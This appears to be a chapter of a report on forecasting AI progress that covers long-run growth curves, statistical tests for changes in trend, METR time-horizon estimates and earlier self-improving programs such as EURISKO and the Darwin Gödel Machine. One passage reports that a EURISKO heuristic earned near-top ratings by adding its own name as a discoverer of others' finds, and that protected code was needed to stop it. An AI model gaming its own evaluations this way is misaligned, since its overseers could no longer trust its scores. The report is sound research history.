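In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to population and world output. They didn't expect infinite output either, and argued that a singularity in a model means a change of regime is approaching, because some factor the model leaves out must become important before the singularity is reached. This makes a fitted singularity more believable but also less informative, since the new regime could bring faster growth, stagnation or collapse. Roodman also finds that such studies don't describe their fitting methods precisely and don't seem to give standard errors.

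### A sequence of exponential modes

A series can also speed up over the long run without any hyperbolic growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. This is the version the economist preferred:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
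|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In the model, the gap arises because the shift from farming to industry is slow and still unfinished.

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours Hanson's model partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbolic curve needs only two or three. Still, a few successive exponentials can look like one accelerating curve when plotted over thousands of years.

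The two readings imply different amounts of warning. On a hyperbolic curve, growth should already be speeding up before the most dramatic acceleration. In Hanson's model, growth can be steady for centuries and then shift to a new rate, so a forecaster who measured drift and volatility before the shift would find no sign that it was coming.

Hanson suggests looking for the new growth mode while it is still small. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. A new activity can grow fast for a long time before it is large enough to change the total. This is a reason to measure how quickly the automated part of AI research is growing, as well as how quickly the best models improve.

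The dates from this model are no more reliable than those from the hyperbolic curves. If the next mode sped up growth by as much as earlier modes did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But that mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996 if it followed as much growth as earlier modes had produced. The timing was little better than a guess because there were only two earlier modes to compare.

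### Putting noise and feedback in one equation

Most of these curves treat history as a smooth path with errors scattered around it. In reality, a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows. Roodman built this into a model of gross world product (GWP), the total value of the world's output:

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW.$$

The term with *s* is the feedback, in which society reinvests part of its output in whatever makes it productive. The term with δ is a steady gain or loss, such as knowledge being forgotten. *dW* is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

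In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, a lucky shock raises the level permanently but doesn't change later growth rates. In Roodman's model it also speeds up later growth, because the growth rate depends on the level of output. Small early differences can therefore shift the takeoff by thousands of years. In one of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still hadn't exploded by AD 5000.

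The main data series has 36 observations, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Historians' estimates of income are sparse before 1500, so Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. The fit gives the oldest observations about a third as much weight as modern ones.

The estimate of *B* is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Most of the real observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

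Nobody should bet at those odds, because they depend on the equation being correct and staying correct at levels of output far outside the data. The chance that it isn't is vastly greater than 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, and reads the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests.

The model also fails an important test. Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier data, then checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. For a good model, these positions should be evenly spread and show no pattern. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four observations since 1990 were low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

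The noise term may be part of the problem. Roodman chose its form because it gives the equation an exact solution, but it makes the same *B* control both the feedback and the volatility. With *B* at 0.55, shocks as a percentage of output should be nearly 20 times larger today than in 10,000 BC. Roodman acknowledges that this inflexibility could mislead estimates of how random history has been.

### Why 2047 is probably too early

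The model works out today's growth rate from the size of the economy and does not directly use how fast the economy has been growing. By the formula for time left, with *B* at 0.55, a singularity 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% a year. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so actual growth was about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate moves the date to around 2069. Starting from 2%, which is closer to long-run growth per person in the richest countries, moves it to around 2110. These dates are rough because the formula ignores noise and depreciation, but the correction is larger than the model's whole margin of error.

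The model also assumes that extra output still creates more of whatever produces new ideas. For most of history that meant more people, but falling birth rates have broken this link. Sufficiently capable AI could restore it, since an economy could then use extra output to build AI researchers as well as raise human ones. But in that case the fitted curve describes growth after such AI exists. Using the curve's singularity date to predict when the AI will arrive would therefore assume what the forecaster wants to find out.

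Roodman argues in defence that steady growth is harder to explain than it looks. Standard economic models produce constant growth only by assuming that something outside the model grows at a constant rate. US population growth, the obvious candidate, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching slowdown in income per person. Research effort may be a better candidate, because it can grow faster than population for a long time as a larger share of people become researchers. In the feedback equation, that growth alone would produce a steady trend.

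The model's infinities also depend on leaving out the depletion of natural resources. Roodman simulated a related economy with several inputs in which production used up these resources. The economy still began to take off, but then resources ran out and output crashed to zero. A long record of accelerating growth can't by itself rule out such a crash.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

AI forecasters have applied similar curves to time horizons. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came with a forecast that gave substantial weight to a *superexponential* curve, which rises faster than any exponential. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

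If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next take 3.6, 3.24 and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is 4/0.1, or 40 months. This is how the curve compares with an exponential that keeps doubling every 4 months:

| Months since the start | 12 | 24 | 36 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential horizon divided by exponential horizon | 1.3 | 6.5 | 7,400 | Infinite |

After a year, the curves are only 30% apart, which is easy to mistake for noise. By the third year, they are very far apart. A forecaster choosing between them early has to rely mainly on theory.

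An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. It would mean that an AI could reliably complete any task that people can, however long, which is possible in principle. Supporters of the curve also argue that a two-year project requires mostly the same skills as a one-year project, so later doublings should be easier than early ones. This is a reasonable argument for some eventual speedup, but it doesn't show that the speedup has begun, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter rather than 3% or 20%. At 3%, the singularity would be 133 months away, compared with 40 months at 10%.

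The blogger titotal objected that the starting horizon has surprisingly little influence on the forecast. The 40-month limit is the same whether AI can now do one-hour tasks or one-minute tasks. The horizon reaches one month of full-time work (about 167 hours) after 22 months if it starts at one hour, and after 30 months if it starts at one minute. Starting 60 times lower therefore adds just over eight months, compared with about two years on the exponential. If the assumed shape of the curve can outweigh a 60-fold difference in what AI can do today, it mostly determines the resulting date.

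Hilton similarly objected that the measurements alone don't justify putting much weight on such a curve. Better measurements at long horizons would help, but METR's current tasks are too short to provide them.

### Testing the third derivative

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a test that doesn't need a particular curve. Orban hypothesizes that AI progress has a sustained positive *jolt*, which is the third derivative of a capability measure, or the rate at which its acceleration changes.

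Ordinary exponential growth also has a positive third derivative. If capability is *e* to the power *kt*, its third derivative is *k*³ times its level, which is positive when *k* is. A test of the sign alone would therefore classify steady exponential progress as jolting.

Orban also defines a version without units, which could work better:

$$J_N = \frac{C'''\,C}{C'\,C''}.$$

This equals 1 for any exponential and 3 for the hyperbolic curve in the worked example. Forecasters could test whether it is above 1 instead of whether the third derivative is above 0. They would still need to justify their choice of scale, because steady progress on the ECI has a third derivative of zero, while the same progress measured in time horizons has a large one.

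Noise is another obstacle. Estimating a third derivative from four equally spaced scores means adding and subtracting them with weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1. If the scores' errors are independent, the result has an error about 4.5 times that of a single score. A forecaster who takes logarithms first can look for a speedup with a second derivative, which needs only three scores and multiplies the error by about 2.4.

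Orban tested a detector on simulated data only. When the data were very noisy, it detected 85% of jolts and raised a false alarm in 15% of the series without one. If one series in ten contained a jolt, about six alarms in ten would be false. Orban accepts that the hypothesis still needs testing on real AI data.

### What a fitted singularity is worth

Long-run fits show that growth rates can change enormously and have tended to rise as the economy has grown. Roodman firmly rejected a model of constant exponential growth using output data going back a million years. This is a good reason not to treat the drift of the past few decades as fixed, and it gives some support to the view that another acceleration is possible.

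The date is much less robust because it depends on the measure and years used in the fit. Roodman's model gives a median of 2175 when fitted to population instead of output. It gives 2041 when the output series includes data from a million years ago, or 2060 if that series also uses annual figures after 1950.

New data can move the projected date just as much. Roodman's model, fitted to his main output series through 2000, gives a median explosion year of 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moves the median to 2047, so the projected explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

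## Testing whether a growth rate has changed

A forecaster can also ask whether the drift has changed at all, without committing to a particular curve. Economists have developed several tests for this, mostly for series such as national output, and the tests differ in what the forecaster has to know in advance. To compare them, take ten invented numbers, the gains of a capability measure in successive half-years on a logarithmic scale:

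| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The first six gains average 1.0 and the last four average 1.4. A lasting change in the average gain is a change in the growth rate, whereas a jump in level would appear as one large gain.

### When the date is known

Suppose developers adopted a new training method after the sixth half-year, so the forecaster had a reason to expect a change then. *Chow's test*, which dates from 1960, compares one fit to the whole record with separate fits before and after the date. If SSR is the sum of squared errors from a fit, *k* is the number of parameters that may change and *n* is the number of observations, the statistic is

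$$F = \frac{(SSR_{\text{whole}} - SSR_{\text{before}} - SSR_{\text{after}})/k}{(SSR_{\text{before}} + SSR_{\text{after}})/(n-2k)}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the parameters are the same on both sides. Here the only parameter is the average gain, so *k* is 1. The squared errors sum to 0.864 with one average and 0.48 with two, which gives an *F* of 6.4. If the drift had not changed, an *F* at least that large would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the forecaster would reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

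Chow's test works badly if the assumed date of the change is wrong. *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003) simulates a series of 200 observations with a jump in the middle. *F* is 377 at the correct date, but only 13 and 11 at dates a quarter and three quarters of the way through, which are still significant because the series is long. With the ten gains, moving the date by one half-year in either direction lowers *F* from 6.4 to less than 2.4, which is too low to be evidence of a change.

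### Searching for the date

Forecasters often pick a date because the data seem to bend there, which makes Chow's 3.5% misleading. The test developed by the econometrician Donald Andrews instead computes *F* at every date in roughly the middle 70% of the record and takes the largest value:

$$\sup F = \max_{0.15n \,\le\, m \,\le\, 0.85n} F(m).$$

The null hypothesis is still that nothing changed, but searching over dates makes a large *F* more likely by chance. In a long record with one parameter, *F* must exceed 3.84 at a known date to be significant at the 5% level. After a search it must exceed 8.68, according to the corrected table for *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003). The largest *F* in the ten gains is again 6.4, because the sixth half-year is also the best-fitting date. That value was significant at a known date, but after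 a search it is below even the 10% limit of 7.12.

These limits can be too lenient for short records. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-parameter equation for US output on about 50 years of quarterly data. The standard theory gave a p-value of 0.8%, but a simulation based on the actual data gave 10.6%, which is not significant. The theory also assumes stationary explanatory variables, and calendar time is not stationary, so a forecaster who fits trend lines to capability levels should simulate the limits instead of looking them up.

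The search leaves out the most recent observations, which matter most for forecasting AI. Andrews later designed a test for changes at the end of the record. It compares the errors in the last few observations with the errors in every earlier run of the same length. In the example, there are only five earlier runs to compare with the last three gains, so the last three would have the largest errors about one time in six by chance. A rise in volatility can also produce a positive result when the drift has not changed.

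Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, shows how long detection can take. Canadian output per worker had grown by an average of 1.4% a year. In simulations, a lasting change of 1.4 percentage points, enough to double that rate or stop growth, could be detected within two years only slightly more than half the time. A change half as large took five years to have an even chance of being detected.

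### Several breaks

Growth may have changed more than once. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, look for the set of break dates that minimises the total squared error,

$$\min_{T_1 < \dots < T_m} \sum_{j=1}^{m+1} SSR_j,$$

where *SSR* with subscript *j* is the squared error within the *j*th segment. Their algorithm reuses the fits for individual segments, so it does not have to refit every combination of dates from scratch. The forecaster can test a null hypothesis of no breaks against several, or test whether one more break improves the fit by more than luck would.

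The usual mistake is finding too many breaks, because each extra break reduces the error. In the ten gains, the best second break comes after the eighth half-year and reduces the squared error from 0.48 to 0.44, which is not evidence that the break is real.

The method also has trouble with the simplest kind of acceleration, a change in growth rate without a jump. Estima, which makes econometric software, warns that the method can't fit an unbroken trend line whose slope changes. Analyzing gains instead of scores avoids this problem but magnifies measurement error, because one score that is too high inflates one gain and deflates the next.

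Even a real break can be hard to date. Hansen's best estimate put the break in the US output equation at the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval three years wide, while a more conservative method gave one thirty years wide.

### Watching results as they arrive

The tests so far look back over a finished record. A forecaster who wants an early warning needs to update after every result. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up forecast errors. Each new gain is compared with the average of the earlier ones, and

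$$CUSUM_t = \sum_{j=k+1}^{t} \frac{w_j}{\hat\sigma_w},$$

where *w* is the forecast error after adjusting for how little data went into the forecast, and σ is the typical size of these errors. Under the null hypothesis of constant parameters, the sum wanders around zero. A lasting change in drift pushes it steadily in one direction. For the ten gains it ends at 3.6, far below the usual 5% limit of 8.5. Zivot notes that other tests are better at detecting changes, and that CUSUM mostly picks up changes in the average.

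A version from industrial quality control reacts faster, but the forecaster must already know the old drift μ and choose the size of increase δ to look for:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - \mu - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

Here *g* is the latest gain. The sum can't go below zero, so years of slow progress don't delay the alarm. Suppose the old drift is 1.0, the volatility is 0.25 per half-year and the forecaster is looking for an increase of 0.4. The alarm threshold determines the balance between false alarms and delay (the averages are approximate):

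| Alarm threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average half-years before a false alarm | 20 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Average half-years to detect a real increase | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Alarm in the ten gains | 7th half-year | 9th half-year | None yet |

A government might choose the lowest threshold if it can easily cancel the precaution, but wait for a higher one if it would have to close a data center.

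*Bayesian online change-point detection* replaces the alarm with a probability. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the *run length* *r*, the number of observations since the last change. With each new observation, the run either ends or grows by one:

$$P(r_t = 0) = H, \qquad P(r_t = r_{t-1}+1) = 1 - H.$$

*H* is the *hazard*, the chance of a change at each step. The method then gives more weight to the run lengths that best predicted the new observation. The result is a probability for every possible date of the last change, so there is no null hypothesis to reject.

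*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out that the method assumes observations within a run are independent draws from one distribution. Correlated shocks can therefore look like a change. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) notes that accurate predictions become difficult when the hazard, the probability of entering a new regime, is very small. A more basic difficulty for AI is that the forecaster has to supply this probability, which is the number in dispute.

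### Testing for explosive growth

The econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test for asset bubbles. It fits the equation

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \alpha + \beta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

to every sufficiently long stretch of the record. For each stretch it divides the estimate of β by its standard error, then takes the largest ratio. The null hypothesis is that β is zero, so the series is a random walk. If β is positive, gains grow with the level, which makes the series explosive. In US share prices relative to dividends since 1871, the test picked out familiar episodes such as the boom before the 1929 crash and the dot-com bubble.

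For AI, the result depends on the scale, as it does in Orban's test. A time horizon that doubles every period has a β of 1, so the forecaster should take logarithms first. A positive β then means faster-than-exponential growth.

Even in logarithms, a single increase in drift can look explosive, because the later gains and the later levels are both higher. Over the whole record of ten gains, β is 0.05 and the ratio is 1.85, almost exactly at the ordinary 5% limit for a single stretch. But a single step between two constant averages fits those gains better than a steady acceleration does. The published limits for the full test also assume that drift is small compared with the noise, which describes AI progress poorly.

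### Switching between regimes

Structural-break tests treat each regime as new. In the *regime-switching model* introduced by the economist James Hamilton in 1989, a series moves back and forth among a fixed set of regimes:

$$g_t = \mu_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad P(s_t = j \mid s_{t-1} = i) = p_{ij}.$$

The regime *s* determines the drift, and *p* gives the *transition probabilities*, the chances of moving from one regime to another. Nobody observes the regime directly, so the forecaster infers it from the gains by *filtering*.

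Suppose the drift is 1.0 in the slow regime and 1.4 in the fast one, and the volatility is 0.25 in both. The chance of switching is 10% per half-year in either direction, and the two regimes start equally likely. After six gains, the filter puts the probability of the fast regime at 5%. Allowing for a possible switch before the seventh gain raises this to about 14%. That gain, 1.5, is 6.8 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one, so the odds of the fast regime rise from 0.16 to 1.09, a probability of 52%. Repeating these two steps gives the first row of probabilities below. The second row uses a 1% chance of switching.

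| Half-year | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest gain | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Probability of fast regime, 10% switching | 5% | 52% | 36% | 94% | 92% |
| Probability of fast regime, 1% switching | 0.5% | 9% | 6% | 63% | 76% |

The model can assign a probability to a return to a regime that appears in its data. With a 10% switching probability, there is a 17% chance that the slow regime will produce the eleventh gain. A longer record with several switches would let the forecaster estimate the switching probabilities as well as the drifts.

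The model has no such estimate for a regime outside the record. Suppose automated research would bring a third regime with a drift of 4. None of the ten gains came from that regime, so they can't be used to estimate its drift. The usual estimate of a transition probability is the number of observed switches divided by the number of opportunities, which here is zero. That zero is weak evidence that the probability is low. Ten half-years would pass without a switch to the third regime 90% of the time if the true chance were 1% per half-year, and 60% of the time if it were 5%. A forecaster can add the third regime by hand, but its drift and probability will come almost entirely from the forecaster's assumptions.

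A study of US productivity by the economists Kahn and Rich shows how much a test's result can depend on which regimes the model allows. Van Norden reports that their model would have detected a switch to faster growth in 1997 within about six quarters. The model allowed a new trend only if it was a return to the patterns of the 1960s. Its estimate of the probability that early 2006 belonged to the slow regime swung from under 10% in September 2006 to over 95% by December 2008, then fell to under 60% fifteen months after that.

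### Why AI series are harder

Economists have decades of quarterly data on national output, but AI forecasters may have only a handful of important models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, estimates the trend for 2024 and early 2025 from six models. Fitting a line to six points uses two degrees of freedom, which leaves four for estimating how noisy the trend is.

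Those models are also not a random sample. Forecasters usually fit trends to models that were at the frontier when they were released, which was true of only 17 of the 33 models in METR's old dataset. This favours models with lucky scores and leaves out disappointing ones. If every model is equally capable and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of four models will score about 0.31 too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 16 about 0.53 too high. Testing more models can therefore look like progress even when capability hasn't changed.

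Errors are also correlated, because every model attempts the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the horizons together, so the slope is more reliable than any single horizon. But this holds only if the error affects old and new models equally. An error in the longest tasks mainly affects the newest models' results, which changes the slope.

Benchmarks also change, much as governments revise economic statistics. Van Norden's Canadian data showed strong evidence of a break in early 1999 until a May 2002 revision of the output figures removed that evidence.

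Finally, forecasters choose what to test after seeing the results. A later version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. If forecasters would have singled out any of the 12 frontier models for such a result, the chance of at least one result that extreme without a change in trend would be about 7%. This correction may be too large, since the newest model is a natural one to check. But Andrews' limits correct only for searching over dates, and forecasters also choose among benchmarks, success rates and sets of models.

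### METR's doubling time

METR saw a possible speedup before it published its first trend. In exploratory work on models from 2023 and 2024, the time horizon doubled about every six months, or about every three months among the 2024 models alone. The researchers thought neither result was robust enough to extrapolate. They added very short tasks to measure models back to GPT-2, released in 2019.

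The longer record gave an estimated doubling time of about seven months. METR's paper also flagged a possible speedup in 2024, because o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the trend, but described the gap as difficult to distinguish from noise. The choice of period strongly affected the forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the paper, reports that using only the 2024 and 2025 models brought forward the date at which AI could do month-long tasks by about two and a half years.

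In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and re-estimated the trend. These are the doubling times in days at each stage, with 95% intervals where METR gave them:

| Estimate | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper, March 2025 | 212 (171–249) | 191 | 104 |
| Later version of the paper | 207 (166–240) | about 170 | 143 |
| January 2026, old tasks | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
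| January 2026, new tasks | 196 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |

The first two figures in the last column are based only on 2024 models, and the figure of 191 excludes the very short tasks. The last figure in the first column is still based on the old tasks for models from before 2023.

The two more recent doubling times fell, from 165 to 131 days and from 109 to 89, mainly because METR changed its set of tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The estimated horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The estimate for GPT-5, released in 2025, rose by 55%, which made the trend since 2024 steeper as well. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the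 times for the other 26.

The 109-day figure is better evidence of a speedup. It uses the old tasks but includes models released after the first paper, and it is close to the original 104 days, so the later models did not return to the seven-month trend. But each figure comes from a separate fit to a chosen period, and none accounts for 2024 having been chosen after looking at the data. The intervals also come mainly from resampling tasks, which doesn't account for how the slope might differ with another set of models.

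The estimate since 2019 barely moved, because a single line fitted to a slow period and a fast one averages their growth rates. Someone who followed only that headline figure would have missed the change.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* took the revision as confirmation and put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. But a reader replied that the 80% horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly until o3, and then return to its earlier slope at a higher level. That pattern would make the speedup more like a prolonged jump in level than a lasting change in growth rate.

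If the pace did change at the start of 2024, METR flagged it nearly 15 months later and had better support for it after 25 months. With doublings every 109 days instead of every 212, the horizon would have been about four times the old trend's value by the first date and ten times by the second. In the earlier worked example of a doubled pace, the forecaster detected the change in seven or eleven months because they knew the old trend and the date of the change.

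*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. This was a compromise, because its author was unsure whether the recent doubling time was really faster. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the author didn't take that number literally, because few tasks were long enough to test the model properly.

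The shortage of long tasks soon made changes in the growth rate harder to detect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, because the best models could already do most of it. A second speedup could then have begun without showing clearly in the time horizons, however good the statistical test.

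## Earlier programs in which AI improved AI

Statistical tests can detect feedback only after it has changed the trend. Programs built to improve AI, or to improve themselves, offer another kind of evidence, because researchers can examine each one to see whether early gains sped up later ones. Even a large gain is only a level jump if it doesn't make the program better at finding the next one. People have been writing such programs for about fifty years.

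### Rules of thumb that find rules of thumb

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that explored elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred basic concepts and around 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to look at next. One heuristic was to examine the extreme cases of anything interesting. Once AM had the concept of a divisor, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, and so to primes. It later found that every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

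AM eventually stopped making discoveries. It could invent concepts, but its heuristics stayed the same, and rules written for sets were not much use in number theory. Lenat and Brown blame AM's limits on its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up (*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*). Lenat therefore designed his next program, EURISKO, to modify its heuristics as well as its concepts. EURISKO was an early attempt at a real feedback loop, since a good heuristic might help find better ones.

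It turned out to be much harder than Lenat had expected because of how AM stored its ideas. Each concept was a short program in the language Lisp, and a small change to such a program often gives another sensible piece of mathematics. For example, if a program that checks whether two lists match item by item loses the comparison of items, it checks only whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of a number. Heuristics needed longer programs, and small changes to those nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat himself made the most important improvement to the program's ability to improve itself, by designing a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts so that small changes usually made sense again.

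In *EURISKO*, Lenat extended the approach to several other subjects, and fleets designed with the program's help won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat sorted through the program's output about twice a day and gave himself 60% of the credit. He also had to stop the program from corrupting its own ratings. One new heuristic earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat fixed this by putting part of the code where the program could not change it.

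Nobody measured whether EURISKO's discoveries were speeding up. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it worked when it did. AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared, as Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987). Lenat decided that such programs lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and spent most of the rest of his career having people enter it by hand.

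### Searching for better networks

Later researchers automated narrower tasks whose results they could measure. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. They trained each design and tested it on small images, and the controller learned to propose designs more like those that scored well. This method, *neural architecture search*, is part of AutoML, a wider effort to automate the choices people make when setting up a model. The search tried 12,800 designs and used about 60 years of processor time. Its best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images, about a tenth of a percentage point better than the best comparable design by people.

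In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared the leading search methods with random search, and their results did the most to lower expectations for the field. Random search had an average error rate of 2.85% on the same images, compared with about 2.8% for one of the best methods, and it slightly beat that method on a language task. Another group found that several well-known methods did, on average, about as well as picking designs at random.

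Random search did well because the programs only arranged a few building blocks that people already knew were good. Almost any arrangement was therefore decent, and there was little room for surprising results. When a Google team in 2020 let a search start from elementary mathematical operations instead, it mostly rediscovered decades-old methods, such as small networks trained by backpropagation.

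Some searches produced valuable results. In 2021 a Google search over variants of the transformer produced a design called Primer, which in one test matched an ordinary transformer with a third of the training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples in an ordinary year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, that one search produced a year of progress, provided the saving holds up in the largest models. But the next search didn't improve by as much, because the search procedure was a separate program and a more efficient transformer only reduced the compute needed for each trial.

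Feedback is easier to build into an *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts a network's internal numbers after each step of training. People designed the standard rules, but a small neural network can learn to do the same job. Google's largest attempt, VeLO, took about 4,000 chip-months to train in 2022. In Google's own tests, it beat a common hand-designed rule on most problems but did poorly on models and training runs much larger than those it was trained on. In a later independent test, it trained networks no faster than well-chosen conventional rules.

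A smaller experiment from 2021 is more interesting here. Luke Metz and colleagues started with a population of random optimisers and had them train one another, with no hand-designed rule in the loop. Progress was very slow at first because random optimisers are very bad at training others, then sped up as the optimisers improved. This was a small example of acceleration through feedback, and it happened in a program that people had left running. However, the size of the optimisers' network and the set of practice problems, both chosen by people, limited how far the optimisers could improve.

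### One percent of a very large bill

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the loop includes a leading language model. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The company used it on the software and chips that it trains Gemini with:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
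|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | 0.7% of worldwide computing power recovered |
| One matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a widely used routine in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |

The middle row shows how much smaller a gain can be for the whole system than for one routine. If the routine takes 19% less time and training takes 1% less, the routine must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even cutting its time to zero would have saved only that 5%.

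These savings were worth a great deal of money to Google, but they are small next to the ordinary pace of progress. When efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of progress. Its feedback effect on further research is even smaller. If the first two savings let Google do 1.7% more with its existing computing power, and labour and computing power have equal weight, research effort would rise by less than 1% and the next discovery would come less than 1% sooner. The saving in labour may matter more, because the agent cut the work of optimising a routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. How much this affects the overall pace depends on how much of the remaining research still needs people.

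A year later, Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports much wider use. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing memory caches, a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the savings were compounding.

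### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such a proof is infeasible for almost any practical change. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead tested each rewrite on coding problems.

The program starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, mostly favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Keeping the weaker agents matters because the best one descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents.

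After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20% for the original. Most of its new features were sensible engineering, such as viewing only part of a file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. On the other test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. About a third of the apparent gain was probably luck, because the search picks whichever agent scores best on a small sample.

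Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents didn't improve the editing. This version improved in the early rounds but its gains quickly tapered off, while the full version kept improving. This is good evidence of some feedback, because the improved agents found gains that the original couldn't, but it isn't evidence of acceleration, which would require later gains to come faster than early ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

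The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. They did try other models with the same code afterwards:

| Model used in the test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

With the simple code, the newer Claude model did no better than the old one, but the evolved code raised the newer model's score by about 40 points. Improvements to the code and the model may therefore multiply each other, and a program that could improve both might do much better than one that can improve only the code. Zhang and colleagues would like a later version to rewrite the scripts that train the model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

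Their procedure for choosing agents was also off limits, much like the protected code in EURISKO. Later programs have started to loosen this restriction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a "Huxley-Gödel Machine" that judges an agent by both its own score and its descendants' performance, since coding well is somewhat different from producing better coders. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a program called Hyperagents allows changes even to the procedure for making modifications.

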